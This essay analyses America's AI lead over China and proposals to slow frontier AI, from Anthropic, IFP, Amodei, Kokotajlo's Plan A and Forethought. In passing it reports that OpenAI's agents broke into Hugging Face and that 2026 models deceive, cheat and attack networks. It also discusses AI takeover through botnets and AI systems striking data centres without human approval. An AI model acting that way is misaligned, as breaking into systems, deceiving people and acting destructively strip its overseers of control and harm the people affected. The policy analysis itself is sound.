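In its May paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American company then released a model that was as big an advance as Mythos Preview, Chinese companies would have nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic estimated that the lead was "at least several months" in May 2026, so it would have to grow a great deal for the better scenario to happen.

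The argument rests on computing power. Chinese companies have excellent engineers, cheap electricity and plenty of data, but not enough chips. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research, it can also run more of those systems. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to lead to an advantage in methods. It cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

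Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation and partly by getting American chips despite export controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law doesn't prevent this because it covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

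Anthropic gave two reasons why a longer lead would help with safety. When Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would also give Washington more influence over how Beijing handles AI safety. OpenAI brought releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 came out, which gives the first reason some support. But Google rushed out its first chatbot because of ChatGPT, and a long lead over China would not reduce pressure from American competitors.

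Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. None of these measures involves an American company slowing down. In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, whereas spending the lead on safety would shrink it.

### Adding up the Institute for Progress's estimate

IFP offered a fuller calculation in August. It estimates that America has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. The advantage in the computing power that each country can actually use is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies get American and allied chips in four ways:

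- Washington has approved some sales, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Chip factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's can make chips for possible front companies in third countries, because the government doesn't enforce its rules against this.
- Chinese companies rent chips from cloud services. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

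IFP wants Congress to close these routes and stop China from buying a type of lithography machine that IFP considers the most important bottleneck in making AI chips. It thinks the advantage could then be far more than a hundredfold.

| Part of IFP's estimate | Months of lead |
|---|---|
| Today, with about ten times China's computing power | About 8 |
| Added by an advantage of well over a hundredfold | "Several" |
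| Added by countering distillation | About 7 |
| Best case | Over 24 |

IFP doesn't say how many months "several" means. The other two figures add up to 15 months, so "several" has to mean more than nine for the total to exceed two years.

That is plausible. On the scale discussed earlier for distillation, each doubling of the computing advantage is worth about three and a quarter months. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold then adds:

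*3.25 × log₂(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 11 months*

The total comes to 26 months. A second check uses IFP's statement that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. If Chinese developers benefit equally, one with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's model about two years later without distillation, and sooner if it added chips in the meantime. Both methods are crude, but they suggest that IFP's best case is about the most its policies could achieve.

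The parts also overlap. Both IFP and Anthropic point out that chip controls weaken distillation, because a developer needs chips to train on the copied answers. Suppose the controls cut the gain from distillation from seven months to three. Stopping distillation would then add only three months to the lead. Adding the full seven to the four already gained from the controls would count those four months twice.

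The seven months also cover more than distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, for all the ways in which Chinese developers benefit from following American ones. For example, they can reuse efficiency improvements that American companies have already proved, or train in the same simulated environments at lower cost. A law against distillation would not prevent either.

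Partial success therefore seems a better assumption. If the computing advantage rose to fiftyfold and a crackdown recovered half of the seven months, the lead would be about 19 months. That is well within Anthropic's range, and that range looks easier to defend than IFP's best case.

The lead would also take time to build. If it is measured by the age of the American model that the best Chinese model can match, it can grow by at most one month each month, even if Chinese progress stops completely. A lead of six or seven months in December 2026 could therefore reach at most about 20 months by the start of 2028. Even a 12-month lead by then would require Chinese developers to advance at little more than half the American speed, and they have roughly kept pace since 2023. The lead would lengthen sooner if it were measured by how long China would need to reach today's American level, because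 a rival moving at half speed needs 16 months to close an eight-month gap.

### What theft would do to the sum

All these figures hold only if nobody steals the weights of the best American model. IFP believes that well-resourced state hackers can currently steal them and that AI companies can't prevent it. A theft could eliminate even a two-year lead.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, grades the security of AI data centres on a scale whose two highest levels, SL-4 and SL-5, are meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. According to IFP, no commercial data centre is close to SL-5. IFP wants the government to build a prototype to which companies could move their most sensitive models. RAND estimates that a small demonstration facility for running models would cost $37–50 million, and a larger one $277–345 million. These are small sums for companies that spend billions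 on chips, but a facility that only runs models wouldn't protect the much larger data centres used for training.

Theft would do the most damage during a pause, because the stolen model would stay level with the best in the world until the pause ended. It would fall behind within months if the leader kept improving its models. If the stolen model could do AI research, the thief could also use it to build better ones, which is why IFP expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority.

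Chip controls would still help if China stole an American model. With a tenth of America's computing power, China could run roughly a tenth as many copies of it, and its research would go more slowly. This is a good reason to want both chip controls and better security, but America can't safely count on a lead measured in months until its companies can protect their weights.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

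Four months after Anthropic's paper, the company's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

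Amodei thinks the time for a pause has come, although he thought the calls for one in 2023 made little sense. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

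By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to align their models and outsiders enough time to check the results, without halting training. He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company admits embedded evaluators from outside. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
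3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

The lead over China sets the limit on the second step. In passages that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

Amodei's numbers are hard to fit together. Delaying a dangerous level of capability by a year uses up a year of the lead, whether the companies stop for a year or work at half speed for two. In November he put the lead over China at six to twelve months, so a one-year delay would use up all of it even on his highest estimate. A two-year delay would require the longest lead Anthropic hoped America might have by 2028, but he expected the danger to arrive in 2027.

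Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than this arithmetic suggests, because China would slow down too. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. If the government limited the companies' computing power or their use of AI in research, the lead would shrink but probably not disappear. Capability rises only slowly with computing power, so on the scale used above, a company that lost half its computing power would fall back by about three months.

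Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, and that pacing might slow the country little or not at all. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. If he is right, America could use its chips to win back months it had spent on safety, provided the export controls held.

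### How others replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run rival companies, expressed support for Amodei, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. They had little to lose by agreeing in principle, since only admitting evaluators required them to do anything immediately.

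President Trump refused, saying that America was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. His refusal matters more than the companies' support, because Amodei's second step needs the government's help. Some of the agreements that would slow the companies are legally difficult for competitors to make on their own.

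Alberto reports that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and shut the country out of global AI governance. Amodei had made the proposal easy to see as a trick by asking for both a slowdown and the largest possible lead over China in the same essay.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He called the essay a step in the right direction, but thought it implied that a slowdown in America alone could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree on it. ChinaTalk concluded that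 America would not necessarily need an agreement to regulate its own companies. Both may be right, because they have slowdowns of different lengths in mind. ChinaTalk was considering moderate limits, while Lifland wants enough time to be confident of aligning superintelligence.

### Slowing down together

Even if the United States led China by two years, no single company could use that lead for safety work. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so one that paused development for seven months would fall behind the others, while the country's lead over China stayed the same. The company would have done its safety work on a model that was no longer the most dangerous one.

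Parrack adds that China might pool its computing power while American companies couldn't. If three American companies equally shared a ninefold advantage, each would have only three times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. Competition among American companies therefore leaves each with a smaller lead, which is harder to spend on safety.

IFP wants the government to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and to set thresholds. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or serving customers. CAISI would write the guidelines, though IFP doesn't want anyone to commit to particular ones yet. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits in the United States, but warns that limiting only American companies could put them at a disadvantage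 to Chinese companies.

In a July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a simpler rule that might require companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research. IFP says the leading companies now spend more on developing new models than on serving customers, so this would cut their research computing by more than half. By the same crude scale, a cut from 50% to 20% would shorten the lead by a little over four months. The rule would slow every American company at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying.

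| Proposal | Length of the American lead | What would make American companies slow together | What China would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | 12–24 months by 2028 | Nothing specific | Talks about safety |
| Kokotajlo, July | Not the main aim | A legal limit on research computing | An invitation to match the limit |
| IFP, August | Over 24 months at best | Government thresholds and incentives | Joint guidelines and work on verification |
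| Amodei, September | As long as possible | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits with government help | Coordination, if both sides can check it |
| AI 2040's Plan A | Allowed to disappear | Each government regulates its own companies | A verified deal and access to research |

Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they can't force it to make one. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Both the evaluators and the tools lack a government that wants to use them.

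### Objections to a longer lead

A government with a longer lead might speed up instead of slowing down. Qian points out that people who want a wider gap also want to push American AI forward, including through AI systems that improve themselves, the process Amodei wants to slow. A government could name in advance the lead at which it would start to slow down, but the proposals from Anthropic, IFP and Amodei include no such promise.

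A longer lead might also make China race harder. Anthropic answers part of this objection by noting that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the American controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. This is reasonable evidence that the controls didn't create China's ambitions, but much weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it expected to be two years behind in a technology that both sides consider militarily decisive.

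Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also doubts that a better model would lead directly to military dominance, because that also depends heavily on manufacturing, energy and logistics. If he is right, a long lead would add less to American security than its advocates expect, but China might still react as if it added a great deal.

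Anthropic's claim that a lead gives America more influence over China has a similar flaw. Kokotajlo has argued that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the side in front. A longer lead should therefore make Beijing keener to negotiate but Washington less willing, and an agreement needs both governments.

### Plan A: letting others catch up

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would give up the lead in exchange for a deal. AI 2040's Plan A follows four principles, as Kokotajlo explained them to Rodriguez:

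- Governments buy time by banning runaway self-improvement.
- Companies publish how they train their models, though not the weights.
- Other companies and countries catch up.
- If the deal fails, everyone returns to roughly where they were before it.

The third principle is the opposite of what Anthropic and IFP recommend. Kokotajlo thinks it would be dangerous in itself for a few companies or governments to have exclusive control of very powerful AI. The first two principles would let others catch up anyway, because the leaders would have slowed down and published their methods.

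America and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. In the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories make, and trace existing ones through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. They would then move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors could inspect what the other was running. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

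Under Plan A, the nearest careless rival would be a secret project with 1.5% of the chips. That would give the careful developers a lead of more than ten years, which neither chip controls nor faster American research could provide. But the plan depends entirely on the inspections. Scott Alexander thinks the necessary devices could be ready in one to two years, while IFP counts barely 50 people working on such technology worldwide and calls none of it mature. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

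According to the plan, China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment.

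The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel the need for any deal, because it leads America in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. It also criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes. In the scenario, the two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other when they disagree about whether a new technique is safe. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be better than the present situation. He conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

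### If the deal collapses

Plan A pauses improvements in software from about 2030 but lets the world keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this would make a collapse more dangerous every year. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought applies this to the growth in the scenario:

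| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time taken, if it would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | A day or less |

Companies would publish every new algorithm, and the participating countries would ban those they judged too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. More countries would also have the chips and knowledge to try this. Each might fear that another was about to cheat and be tempted to cheat first.

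In such a race, a two-week lead could be enough to reach superintelligence first, but it would leave no time for safety work. American companies now lead by a few months, so if Plan A failed, a careful developer could have much less time than it would have had without the deal.

The AI Futures Project knows about this problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction as a remedy. America would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them coded permission. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If one country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres, and the cheating country would lose what it had hoped to gain.

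Forethought sees three weaknesses in this arrangement. The other side might take days to detect cheating, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheating country might defend its data centres with troops, or copy its model elsewhere before losing them. Forethought worries most that the other side might decide not to strike, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Since new data centres could be built quickly, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by the 2030s would be most of the physical economy. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which discourages a country from striking first, this arrangement works only if a country is willing to strike first when it finds cheating.

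Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a plan meant to prevent AI from taking control would then give AI systems the power to destroy much of the economy.

The harm from a collapse of the deal depends on what would have happened without one. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one later makes things only slightly worse. If computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual, with perhaps a 10% risk of extinction, Plan A could create a fast explosion that wouldn't have happened. Forethought also worries that China would be in a much stronger position if the deal failed, because it would have nearly caught up in chips and algorithms. It still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than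 it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Less computing power would then be available if the deal broke down. This has drawbacks, since software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but it is more confident about starting with a chip freeze, which is easier to reverse. A government that regretted the freeze could build more chips, whereas one that regretted allowing more chips would have to persuade their owners to destroy them.
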